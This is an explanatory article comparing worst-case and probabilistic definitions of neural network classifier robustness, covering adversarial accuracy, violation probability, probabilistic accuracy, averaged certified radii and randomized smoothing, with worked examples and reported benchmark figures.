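# Probabilistic and worst-case robustness of neural networks, at one input and across a whole network

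## Two ways to define robustness around an input

The robustness of a neural network is the degree to which its answers stay correct when its inputs change slightly. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which are networks that take an input such as a photograph and return one label from a fixed list ("cat", "truck", the digit 7). A photograph can change because the camera adds noise or the lighting shifts, and sometimes people alter an image on purpose to make the classifier return a wrong label.

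There are two main ways to measure robustness around a given input. The older measure is whether any small change to the input would make the classifier err. The newer one is the probability that a randomly drawn change would cause an error. Researchers commonly rate a whole network by averaging the older measure's yes-or-no results over a dataset. Wang, Webb and Rainforth argued in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) that this average can be very misleading, even dangerous, where changes arise at random.

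### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Each image in MNIST, a standard test collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so it is a point x in a 784-dimensional space. The classifier f assigns a label to every point in that space. The network computes a score for each label, and f(x) is the label with the highest score. A change to the image is a second list of numbers, δ, added pixel by pixel to give the changed image x′ = x + δ.

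It seems natural to expect that a good classifier gives x and a barely different x′ the same label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that this expectation fails. For an image x and a wrong label l of their choosing, they looked for the smallest change r that produces that label:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

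Here ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of r. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. For every network and every sample they tried, they found a changed image that the network got wrong but a person could hardly tell from the original. They named these images adversarial examples. They altered a set of pictures that AlexNet, a well-known network for photographs, had recognised correctly, so that it labelled them all "ostrich". *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) highlighted their finding that the same adversarial example often fools several networks, even ones with different designs or different training data.

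The 2013 paper also includes an early comparison with random noise. For an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units, chosen changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images. Szegedy and colleagues pictured adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits. Worst-case robustness depends on whether such a pocket exists near an input, while probabilistic robustness depends on how much space it occupies.

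### The worst case: does any allowed change cause an error?

Any worst-case definition needs a limit on the changes, because an unlimited change could replace an image of a cat with one of a truck. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) attached to each input a perturbation set Δ, the set of changes an attacker is allowed to make. This set usually contains all changes up to a fixed size ε, measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so ε = 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ₂ norm is the Euclidean length of the change. Researchers choose ε small enough that a person would still give the changed image its original label.

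With the perturbation set fixed, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, could write down binary local robustness. A network is robust at x within ε if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The minimal adversarial distance is the size at which this property first breaks:

d(x) = inf { ε ≥ 0 : f is not robust at x within ε }

The formula has an infimum where one might expect a minimum because errors may begin just beyond some distance without occurring at it.

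Suppose an image has only two pixels, the perturbation set is the square of changes (δ₁, δ₂) with both between −1 and 1, and the network errs whenever δ₁ + δ₂ exceeds 1.8. The errors fill a small triangle in one corner of the square, so the network is not robust at this input. Its minimal adversarial distance in the ℓ∞ norm is 0.9, because an error occurs only if at least one pixel changes by more than 0.9.

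Computing d(x) is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, the most common kind of artificial neuron, so exact methods do not scale to large networks (Weng, Chen and colleagues, *PROVEN*, 2018). Many methods instead compute a certified radius, a distance within which the prediction provably does not change. Some researchers average this radius over a dataset.

The commonest score for a whole network is adversarial accuracy:

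adversarial accuracy = share of pairs (x, y) for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ in Δ

where y is the true label of x. One bad change anywhere in the perturbation set is enough to fail an input. The quantity is closely tied to the training objective that Mądry and colleagues made standard:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters and L for the loss, which is large when the network does badly. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the most damaging allowed change to each input, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing θ to make the average of the resulting losses as small as possible. If L is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, this average is the share of inputs that the network gets wrong under at least one allowed change, which is one minus adversarial accuracy.

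In practice, researchers approximate the inner maximum with an attack algorithm. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and moves the image back into the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. Any error an attack finds is real, but an attack can miss errors that exist, so this method can overestimate adversarial accuracy but not underestimate it.

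Bastani and colleagues observed the problem in an experiment. They fine-tuned an MNIST network on adversarial examples that the 2013 method had found. The fine-tuned network looked more robust than the original when they tested both with that same method, but not when they used their own search, which is based on linear programming.

Their paper also introduced two statistics. Adversarial frequency is the probability, over inputs x, that d(x) ≤ ε. Adversarial severity is the average of d(x) among the inputs where d(x) ≤ ε, so despite the name, a smaller number is worse. Only the input is drawn at random, so adversarial frequency does not measure how often a random change to an input does damage. At each input, it depends only on whether d(x) ≤ ε. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) lists both statistics as global measures built on pointwise robustness.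 Adversarial frequency is one minus adversarial accuracy, apart from differences in how the two treat borderline distances and which errors they count.

### The probability that a random change causes an error

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2019), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, treat the change to the input as random. They argue against asking only whether a network is robust, using the example of a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. Such a network will almost certainly have some adversarial examples, and if it had none, it would probably be too large for anyone to prove it. The manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is safe to sell. Knowing only that the network is "not robust" is little help with that decision, and most applications tolerate some risk.

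Their measure has two ingredients. The first is a perturbation distribution p, which says how likely each changed version of the input is. It could be uniform over all x′ within ε of x. The second is a property function s, which is zero or more exactly when something has gone wrong. For a classifier they take

s(x′) = highest score of any other label at x′ − score of the original label at x′

The violation probability at x is then

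v(x) = ∫ 1{ s(x′) ≥ 0 } p(x′) dx′

The indicator 1{ } equals 1 where the condition in the braces holds and 0 elsewhere, so the integral is the total probability of the changed inputs on which the network errs. In the two-pixel example, the triangle of errors has area 0.02 and the square has area 4, so uniform random changes give a violation probability of 0.5%.

The property function need not involve labels. Webb and colleagues also describe a network that steers an unmanned aircraft away from a second aircraft, where a violation is an event that leads to a collision.

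To score a whole network, Wang and colleagues averaged over the inputs as well and called the result the total statistical robustness metric. It is the network-wide violation probability:

V = average over (x, y) of the probability that f(x′) ≠ y, with x′ drawn from p around x

V is an average of probabilities, so it is itself the probability that a random input with a random change produces an error. This is the error rate on randomly changed inputs. If the perturbation distribution shrinks until it puts all its weight on x, V becomes the ordinary error rate on unchanged data. Wang and colleagues offer V as a complement to adversarial accuracy rather than a replacement.

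One thing V leaves out is how the errors spread over the inputs. A value of 1% could mean that every image fails under one change in a hundred. It could also mean that one image in a hundred fails under every change while the rest never do. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, used a score that tells these cases apart:

ProbAcc(ρ) = share of pairs (x, y) for which the probability that f(x + δ) ≠ y is at most ρ

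This is probabilistic accuracy at tolerance ρ. With ρ set to 0.1%, the first of those two networks scores 0% and the second scores 99%. Like adversarial accuracy, it is the share of inputs that pass a test, but an input can now pass even if the network fails on a small fraction of the allowed changes.

Robey and colleagues report all of these scores for the same networks, which shows how far apart the scores can be. The figures below are for a network trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The perturbation set is the ℓ∞ ball with ε = 8/255, and the random changes are drawn uniformly from it.

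| Score | Value |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on unchanged images | 94.38% |
| Average accuracy over 100 random changes per image (estimates 1 − V) | 91.31% |
| ProbAcc at ρ = 0.1 | 86.35% |
| ProbAcc at ρ = 0.05 | 84.20% |
| ProbAcc at ρ = 0.01 | 79.17% |
| Adversarial accuracy, estimated with PGD | 1.25% |

For almost four in five images, at least 99% of the allowed changes cause no error, but an attack still finds a change that causes one for nearly all of those images.

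The idea of tolerating a few bad cases is older than neural networks. Robey and colleagues trace it to operations research, control theory and the analysis of algorithms, where researchers found that a few rare events account for most of the drawbacks of worst-case guarantees. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), restates the aim as robustness "to most rather than to all perturbations".

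### Two other probabilistic definitions

Late in 2018, Weng and colleagues arrived at nearly the same quantity through work on formal proof. They were concerned with random noise from data quantisation, preprocessing and a sensor's surroundings. Their method considers a single input and a distribution of random changes around it. It computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that the margin, which is the score of the predicted label minus the score of one rival label, stays positive under those changes.

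Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, criticised binary local robustness as both too strong and too weak. It is too strong because a network can fail it over changes that may practically never happen, and too weak because robustness at one input doesn't guarantee robustness at any other. Requiring local robustness at every input, which they call global robustness, fixes the second problem but makes the first much worse. On a connected space of inputs, only a classifier that gives every input the same label can be globally robust, because a chain of small steps joins any two points and no step may change the label.

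Their alternative draws two inputs, x and x′, from the distribution of real inputs. Writing F for the network's vector of outputs, it requires

P( ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ k‖x′ − x‖, given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − ρ

When two real inputs are close together, the distance between their outputs must nearly always be at most k times the distance between the inputs. This bound is a Lipschitz condition. The definition uses no artificial noise, so it doesn't require choosing a perturbation distribution. But it doesn't directly constrain labels. Two inputs on either side of a decision boundary can satisfy the bound and still get different labels, and a steep change in the scores can break the bound without changing the label. The condition also applies only to close pairs, which are rare among independent draws from data such as photographs. Mangal and colleagues proposed an algorithm for checking the property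 but had not yet tried it on real networks. Later work has mostly used the version with one input and a distribution around it.

### Binary robustness as the case of probability zero

Webb and colleagues connect the two families of definitions by observing that the classical verification question, whether any counterexample exists, corresponds to asking whether the violation probability v(x) is exactly zero. If no allowed change causes an error, v(x) must be zero. The reverse does not quite follow, because changes that cause errors can exist but have a total probability of zero.

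The perturbation distribution p must cover the whole perturbation set, because errors in a region that p never reaches add nothing to v(x). The uniform distribution meets this requirement. Even with this distribution, v(x) can be zero when an adversarial example exists, if the errors occupy a set of measure zero. Such a set may contain points but has no volume, like a single point in a square or a line across it. If the boundary in the two-pixel example moves so that the network errs only when δ₁ + δ₂ is at least 2, the only allowed change that causes an error is the corner where both pixels move by exactly 1. That corner is an adversarial example, so the binary verdict is "not robust", but the probability of drawing it is zero, so the violation probability is also zero.

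Robey and colleagues handle this with the essential supremum, the smallest upper bound on the loss that holds except on a set of probability zero. It can be lower than the true worst-case loss but never higher. ProbAcc at ρ = 0 is therefore at least as high as adversarial accuracy, and it never decreases as ρ increases.

For ordinary networks the discrepancy is very small. Their scores vary continuously with the input, so if a rival label is strictly ahead at some point in the ball, it is also ahead in a neighbourhood of that point, which has positive volume. Only violations that are exact ties, as at the corner above, can have zero probability. Ties count as violations here because the definition uses s(x′) ≥ 0 rather than s(x′) > 0. A more serious problem in practice is a violation probability that is positive but far too small for simulation to detect.

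### What counts as an error

So far, "the network errs" has had more than one meaning. The formula for binary robustness compares the new prediction with the old one, while the formula for adversarial accuracy compares the new prediction with the true label. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the literature by three definitions of error. In these definitions, c(x) is the true label of x.

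| Definition | x′ is an error if | What one must know |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | the network's own answers |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | the true label of the original input |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | the true label of the changed input |

All three definitions agree if the network classifies x correctly and the change is too small to alter the true label. Both assumptions are reasonable for a correctly classified photograph with faint noise added. If either fails, the definitions can give very different answers.

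A network that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" never changes its prediction, so by the first definition it has a violation probability of zero and an infinite minimal adversarial distance at every input. It is also wrong about nine images in ten. For this reason, Wang and colleagues moved to the corrupted-instance definition, which compares the prediction with the true label and gives the all-cat network a network-wide violation probability of 90%.

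Conversely, a perfect classifier can be judged not robust. Somewhere between a clear 3 and a clear 8, the true label changes, and a perfect classifier changes its answer at the same place. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions can both count that as a failure. The error-region definition does not, and Diochnos and colleagues recommend it as the default.

They use a simple learning problem to show how much the choice of definition can matter. The inputs are random strings of bits, and a rule answers "yes" when every bit on its list is 1. Suppose the true rule has 10 bits on its list and the learned rule has 100. By their formulas, changing the learned rule's answer takes about 50 bit flips on average, but reaching a string that the learned rule gets wrong takes at most 11. Measured by prediction change, the learned rule therefore looks more than four times as robust as it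 is.

The error-region definition is hard to use in practice because it needs true labels for changed inputs, and Wang and colleagues note that these labels usually do not exist. Most work therefore uses the prediction-change definition for single inputs, as Webb and colleagues do, and the corrupted-instance definition for scores over a dataset. It relies on ε being small enough that the true label stays the same.

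Researchers also differ on whether to include inputs that a network misclassifies before any change. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained networks, computes its probabilistic scores over correctly classified images only. It criticizes the code behind the 2022 results for including misclassified images, arguing that a stable wrong answer is not robustness. This objection would be decisive against a score that measures only whether the prediction changes. It has less force against ProbAcc as Robey and colleagues define it, because that formula compares the prediction with the true label and so counts a stable wrong answer as a failure.

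Either convention is workable, but figures computed under different conventions are not directly comparable. *PRBench* computes ProbAcc only over the images that a network classifies correctly when they are unchanged. One conventionally trained network in the benchmark has an accuracy of 94.85% on unchanged images and a ProbAcc of 89.82% at ρ = 0.01, so it meets the ProbAcc criterion on roughly 85% of all images. *PRBench* divides adversarial accuracy by all test images, so the two scores have different denominators. Leaving out misclassified images raises ProbAcc most for networks that make many mistakes on unchanged images.

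## What is lost when worst-case verdicts are averaged over inputs

One bad change is enough to fail an input, so adversarial accuracy does not measure how the network behaves under the other changes. Wang and colleagues base their case against averaging on this.

If a network misclassifies an image under one allowed change in a million, and further training raises that to half of the allowed changes, its adversarial accuracy stays the same because the image had already failed. The score rises only when an image goes from having some adversarial example to having none. A developer who wants a high score therefore does best to make as many inputs as possible completely robust, and can neglect the rest without lowering the score.

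Scoring a network this way makes sense if an attacker picks the changes, because the attacker would use the one in a million that makes the network fail. Wang and colleagues are concerned with changes that arise by chance, such as errors in a car's sensors. For those, it matters a great deal whether the network fails on one change in a million or one in two.

Figures from Zhang and colleagues show how much information the verdicts can lose. Their conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network has an adversarial accuracy of 0.0% against AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, for changes of about 0.03 per pixel value. The score must stay at zero for any larger size, because a larger perturbation set contains every change in the smaller one. Under uniform noise, however, the network gets worse as the size grows. On images that it classifies correctly when they are unchanged, it stays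 correct under 97.64% of random changes of up to 0.03, but only 61.65% at 0.1 and 47.07% at 0.12. A second network, trained on noisy images, stays correct under 70.48% of random changes at 0.12, but its adversarial accuracy is also about zero, so that measure does not distinguish the two networks.

### The medical-imaging case

Wang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a network that classifies disease from medical images, which contain random noise because scanners are imperfect and differ between hospitals. Training for worst-case robustness might produce network A, which is fully robust on 80% of test images but often misclassifies the other 20% because of noise. They would prefer network B, which is fully robust on far fewer images but withstands 95% of random changes overall.

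Whether B is in fact better depends on a number that the example leaves open. Let w be A's average violation probability on the 20% of images where it is not fully robust. The other 80% contribute no errors, so

V for network A = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × w = 0.2w

For network B, V is 5%, so network A is worse under noise whenever w exceeds 25%. A's adversarial accuracy of 80% doesn't determine w. If noise causes errors half the time on the other 20% of scans, A misclassifies 1,000 scans in every 10,000, against 500 for B. If it causes errors one time in ten on those scans, A misclassifies only 200.

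In the CIFAR-10 results that Wang and colleagues report, the adversarially trained network resembles A, though the reversal is small. Its adversarial accuracy is 40.1%, compared with 0.0% for the conventionally trained network. Under uniform noise of roughly 8/255, however, the conventional network is slightly better, classifying 89.4% of noisy images correctly against 88.1%.

However, the cause is different from the one in the medical example. The adversarially trained network also gets 88.1% of *unchanged* images right, so the noise doesn't change its overall accuracy. It trails because it makes more mistakes even without noise. The conventional network gets 92.9% of unchanged images right, and the noise lowers its accuracy by 3.5 points.

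The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how often noise causes errors on the images an attacker can break. Their network trained on PGD attacks classifies 83.83% of unchanged images correctly, and 46.34% of all images survive AutoAttack, so the attack breaks the remaining 37.49%. Uniform noise of up to 0.03 causes errors on correctly classified images only 0.37% of the time. Even if all those errors fall on the breakable images, the average violation probability there is about 0.8%, far below 25%.

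A plausible explanation is that training minimises the worst-case cross-entropy rather than the pass-or-fail score. This loss falls when the network assigns more probability to the right label in the worst case, even if the input still fails. Training therefore gives less incentive to neglect hopeless inputs than the score alone would suggest. The medical case is a valid warning about what adversarial accuracy does not rule out, but it does not fit these results as a prediction of how adversarially trained networks behave under small noise.

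### What adversarial accuracy guarantees about noise

Adversarial accuracy limits the errors that noise can cause, provided that the noise never leaves the perturbation set. We can prove this one input at a time. Let a(x) be 1 if some allowed change makes the network mislabel x, and 0 otherwise. Let v(x) be the violation probability at x, with errors judged against the true label.

If a(x) = 0, no allowed change causes an error. The noise consists only of allowed changes, so v(x) = 0. If a(x) = 1, then v(x) is at most 1, because it is a probability. In both cases v(x) ≤ a(x). Averaging over the inputs gives

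V ≤ 1 − adversarial accuracy

*Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) proves a version of this inequality that uses certified accuracy, the share of inputs for which some method proves that no allowed change causes an error. This version is safer in practice because certified accuracy can only understate true adversarial accuracy, so one minus certified accuracy is a valid upper limit on V. An attack can miss errors, which would make a limit based on it too low.

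A high certified score settles the medical case even if w is unknown. If a method could prove network A robust on 96% of images, A's violation probability would be at most 4%, and A would beat B however badly A did on the remaining images.

A low score settles very little. For noise inside the perturbation set, the exact relation is

V = (1 − adversarial accuracy) × w

where w is again the average violation probability on the inputs that are not fully robust. It can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. If every input looked like the two-pixel example, with errors only in one small corner of the square, adversarial accuracy would be zero and the limit on V would be 100%. The actual value would be 0.5%.

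The limit is almost as loose for the conventionally trained network that Zhang and colleagues tested. Its adversarial accuracy is 0.0%, so the limit is a trivial 100%. The network classifies 94.85% of unchanged images correctly, and 97.64% of random changes to those images leave the answer correct, so it is correct on at least 0.9485 × 0.9764 = 92.6% of noisy images. Its network-wide violation probability is therefore at most 7.4%.

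Mu and Lim illustrate the missing information with a case in which half of all inputs have no adversarial examples, and on the other half an unknown share of changes, up to T, causes errors. The overall chance of an error is then at most T/2. Knowing that 50% of inputs are robust doesn't help a user who doesn't know T. The user also can't tell in advance whether a new input belongs to the robust half.

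The condition that noise stays inside the perturbation set is more restrictive than it looks. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so the inequality needs an extra term:

V ≤ 1 − adversarial accuracy + probability that the noise leaves the perturbation set

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If the noise on each value is independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of ε/3, the noise on any one value exceeds ε in size only 0.27% of the time, but more than 99.9% of noisy images have at least one value where it does, and so leave the set. The extra term is then close to 1 and the inequality is useless. With a standard deviation of ε/5, only about 0.2% of noisy images leave the set, and the inequality is nearly as good as before.

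### Averaging distances instead of verdicts

A researcher can avoid choosing a single ε by averaging the minimal adversarial distance d(x). *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defined robustness as the mean of d(x) over the training points. It counted a classifier as not robust if this mean was far below the average size of the change needed to turn a training point into one from the opposite class.

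The distance at one input carries more information than a pass or a fail. The trouble comes with the mean, because one very robust input can make up for many fragile ones. Consider two networks, each tested on ten inputs:

| | Uneven network | Even network |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal adversarial distances | nine at 0.1, one at 9.1 | ten at 0.9 |
| Mean distance | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Inputs that some change of size 0.5 can break | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

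The uneven network has the higher mean, but an attacker who can make changes of size 0.5 can break nine of its inputs and none of the even network's.

To see where the higher mean comes from, write the mean distance in terms of adversarial accuracy:

mean of d(x) = ∫₀^∞ (adversarial accuracy at size ε) dε

This holds because an input with distance d passes at every size below d, so it adds d to the total. The uneven network has an adversarial accuracy of 100% up to size 0.1 and 10% from there to 9.1, which gives 0.1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.0. Sizes above 0.9 contribute 0.82 of this. If only changes of up to 0.5 matter, most of the score comes from irrelevant sizes, some of which may be large enough to change the true label.

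One simple fix is to cap every distance at some maximum. With a maximum of 1, the uneven network scores 0.19 and the even one still scores 0.9. Another is to use the median, which also puts the networks in the right order here, at 0.1 against 0.9. Replacing the attacker with random noise does not fix the problem. The 2015 paper also measured tolerance of uniform noise, again by finding a noise level for each training point and averaging the levels, and one very tolerant point can raise that mean just as easily. The average certified radius, which averages proven lower limits on d(x), has the same weakness.

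Reporting the whole curve of adversarial accuracy against ε avoids the problem. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed such curves. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, then showed that which network looks better can depend on the ε chosen. They compared small CIFAR-10 networks trained by several methods, using attacks to estimate the share of test images that an attacker can make a network misclassify. The robust loss in the table below is a training objective based on a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss.

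| Largest change per pixel value | Adversarial training | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 38% | 43% |
| 4/255 | 68% | 57% |
| 8/255 | 92% | 73% |

Of four robust networks, the one produced by adversarial training was the best at a perturbation size of 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. Both sizes are within the range that researchers normally use for CIFAR-10. But Risse and colleagues examined 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 of them gave results for only one size.

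They also found that the curves for two networks, one for MNIST and one for a similar collection of clothing images, change slope near the ε used in training. This could mean that training had moved the decision boundary just past the perturbation size used for scoring. Wang and colleagues worry about a similar incentive, in which a network gets full credit for passing at exactly ε and no extra credit for robustness beyond it.

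Even a complete robustness curve records only the distance to the nearest error at each input. Webb and colleagues object that this minimal distance gives little information about how common adversarial examples are. In the two-pixel square, a network that errs whenever δ₁ + δ₂ exceeds 1.8 has a minimal distance of 0.9 in the ℓ∞ norm and a violation probability of 0.5%. If it errs instead whenever δ₁ alone exceeds 0.9, the minimal distance is still 0.9, but the errors fill a strip along one side of the square and the violation probability is 5%. Random noise then causes ten times as many errors, even though the robustness curve is the same.

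### When the average of verdicts is the right number

Suppose a fraudster is changing the medical images to support false insurance claims, and can see each scan and make any allowed change to it. Against this fraudster, network A fails on 20% of scans. If B is fully robust on 30% of scans, it fails on the other 70%. Adversarial accuracy correctly ranks A above B, but V ranks B above A if w is above 25%.

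In their original proposal for a probabilistic measure, Webb and colleagues concede that against an explicit and effective adversary, the distance to the closest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are.

So adversarial accuracy is a proper average with a clear meaning. It is the probability that a randomly drawn input survives an attacker who has a free choice among the allowed changes. It misleads people who read it as a forecast of errors under noise, which is an answer to a different question. The right measure depends on who or what chooses the input and the change:

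| Input chosen by | Change chosen by | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| chance | chance | V |
| chance | attacker | 1 − adversarial accuracy |
| attacker | chance | the largest v(x) over all inputs |
| attacker | attacker | 100% if any input has an adversarial example, otherwise 0% |

The bottom row is a problem even when adversarial accuracy is used to measure security. An attacker who can choose which scan to submit, as well as how to alter it, needs only one scan on which the network is not robust. Against such an attacker, an adversarial accuracy of 99% may be no better than one of 50%, except that a suitable scan is harder to find. Averaging over inputs is appropriate only if the attacker cannot choose them.

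### Does only the probabilistic measure apply to a whole network?

Wang and colleagues make a broader claim as well. Unlike adversarial risk, which is the average worst-case loss, their framework "naturally applies at a network-wide level", and the reason they give is the law of total expectation. This law, also known as the tower law, lets one compute an average in stages. One first averages within each group and then averages the results, giving each group its proper weight:

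E[ E[b given a] ] = E[b]

Here a is the input, and b is 1 if the network errs on a randomly changed version of it and 0 otherwise. The inner average is the violation probability at one input, and the outer average is V. Because both steps are averages, they combine into one, so V is the error rate on noisy inputs. Mu and Lim describe the same connection and conclude that robustness in this sense is a special kind of correctness.

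Adversarial accuracy is found by searching for the worst change to each input and then averaging over inputs. These two steps do not merge into a single average, as averaging over noise and over inputs does, because the worst change depends on the network. A tester can therefore add noise to a set of images once and run any number of networks on it, but has to repeat an attack for each network. One noisy copy of each image also gives an unbiased estimate of V, and Wang and colleagues found that one copy was often accurate enough.

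The claim is correct if "naturally" refers to this convenience, but it doesn't follow that adversarial accuracy is any less a property of the whole network. Both measures use the same outer average, and averaging pass-or-fail verdicts is as legitimate as averaging probabilities. Wang and colleagues themselves write adversarial risk as a standard risk whose loss function takes the maximum over allowed changes. The choice of loss function depends on where the changes come from, not on the law of total expectation.

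They also argue that worst-case robustness is harder to justify for a whole classifier than for one input, because a perfectly robust classifier must withstand every change to every input, which is very rarely achievable. This is true, but a violation probability of exactly zero across all inputs is nearly as hard to achieve, and either measure can be used to compare networks that are not perfectly robust.

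### What a mean violation probability hides

V is also an average, so it doesn't show how errors are distributed across inputs. Suppose two networks for reading scans both have a V of 5%. One errs 5% of the time at every input, while the other always errs at one input in twenty and never at the rest.

For some purposes the difference is large. Suppose a hospital scans each patient three times, with independent noise each time, and takes the majority answer. The spread-out network then errs on about 0.7% of patients, because at least two of the three scans have to go wrong. The concentrated network still errs on 5%, because it gives those patients the same wrong answer every time. If instead a single error does lasting harm and each patient has a hundred scans, the spread-out network is far worse. It errs at least once on more than 99% of patients, while the concentrated network errs on only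 5%.

The estimate with one noisy copy per image can't distinguish these networks, because both networks fail on about 5% of the copies. Two independent copies per image are enough to tell them apart, because both copies fail for 0.25% of images with the spread-out network and for 5% with the concentrated one.

A mean also barely changes when inputs that are already fairly robust become more so. Wang and colleagues observe that a small group of non-robust inputs usually dominates the average. They count this as an advantage because poor estimates of tiny probabilities then hardly affect the result. But if a developer reduces the violation probability at nine inputs in ten from one in a thousand to one in a billion, V falls by less than 0.1 percentage points. Webb and colleagues preserved such differences by plotting the median and quartiles of the logarithm of v(x) over 50 MNIST images. Their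 plots extend down to a floor of e⁻²⁵⁰, and almost all of that range would be indistinguishable from zero on a linear scale.

The full distribution of v(x) over the inputs repairs both faults. Probabilistic accuracy at tolerance ρ is one point on it, and plotting ProbAcc(ρ) for every ρ from 0 to 1 gives the whole distribution. For the spread-out network, the curve stays at 0% until ρ reaches 5% and then jumps to 100%. For the concentrated network, it starts at 95% and reaches 100% only at ρ = 1. V is the area above the curve:

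V = ∫₀¹ (1 − ProbAcc(ρ)) dρ

and this area is 5% for both. If the noise covers the whole perturbation set, the curve's value at ρ = 0 is in effect adversarial accuracy, so one curve contains both network-wide scores.

A single point on the curve already limits V from both sides. Mu and Lim derive the two limits, which in their simplest form are

ρ × (1 − ProbAcc(ρ)) ≤ V ≤ 1 − (1 − ρ) × ProbAcc(ρ)

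The left bound holds because every input that fails the test has a violation probability above ρ. The right bound holds because inputs that pass contribute at most ρ each and inputs that fail contribute at most 1. Mu and Lim see the tolerance ρ as a weakness of probabilistic accuracy, because a tester can raise the score by choosing a larger ρ. They use these bounds to put results at different tolerances on a common scale.

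ProbAcc scores at several tolerances together show how errors are distributed across images. Robey and colleagues tested a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network with a V of about 8.7%, and its scores at tolerances of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 divide the images into groups. The 86.35% of images that pass at 0.1 contribute at most 1.3 percentage points to V, which is the total if each has the highest violation probability its group allows. The other 13.65% must account for at least 7.4 points, or about 85% of all errors, and their average violation probability is between 54% and 63%. This network is much closer to the concentrated kind than to the spread-out kind, partly because it misclassifies 5.62% of images before any noise is added.

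Wang and colleagues plotted the estimated violation probabilities of all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for two networks, one trained on uniform noise and one on PGD attacks. In both, more than 80% of the images had an estimate of zero. The noise-trained network had many images with intermediate values, while the adversarially trained network had nearly all images at one extreme or the other. They conclude that noise training does better under noise, at 92.4% correct against 88.1%, by giving as many images as possible some robustness. Most of the gap seems to have a simpler explanation, since the noise-trained network is also more accurate on unchanged images, at 92.2% against 88.1%. The adversarially trained network probably fails under all noise mainly on images that it already gets wrong without any.

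The noise-trained network also shows why one shouldn't read adversarial accuracy off the left end of a sampled curve. Random sampling found no errors on more than 80% of the test images, but attacks succeeded on all but 0.2% of the test images.

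## Proofs and experiments on the average certified radius

Researchers have examined the average certified radius more closely than any other way of averaging worst-case results. It became a standard score for randomised smoothing, a method that can prove even a very large network robust up to some distance from an input. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argued that the score had biased research on the method and that the field should stop using it.

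### How randomised smoothing certifies a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that most later work uses. The method starts from an ordinary network f, the base classifier, and builds a smoothed classifier g from it. To classify an input x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of x, runs f on every copy and returns the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability that f gives this answer on a noisy copy. If p_A is above one half, g gives the same answer everywhere within a Euclidean distance of

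R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and about 1 for p = 0.84. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.84, the certified radius is therefore about 0.5.

The proof covers the worst case for g when an attacker moves x by δ. Among base classifiers with the same p_A, the one most affected by the move has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. Given p_A, this boundary lies exactly σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. If δ is shorter than this distance, more than half of the noisy copies still fall on the original side of the boundary, so the majority answer does not change. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from p_A alone.

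The guarantee covers g but not f, which may have adversarial examples close to every input. These don't affect g's prediction as long as they are rare among the noisy inputs that f classifies for the vote. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 28, while g can only certify radii below 2.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the majority answer, then 100,000 more to compute a lower confidence limit on p_A, which has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding the true value. If the limit is above one half, they put it into the formula; otherwise, they certify nothing. According to *RRISE* (2026), this takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor for the 50,000 test images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

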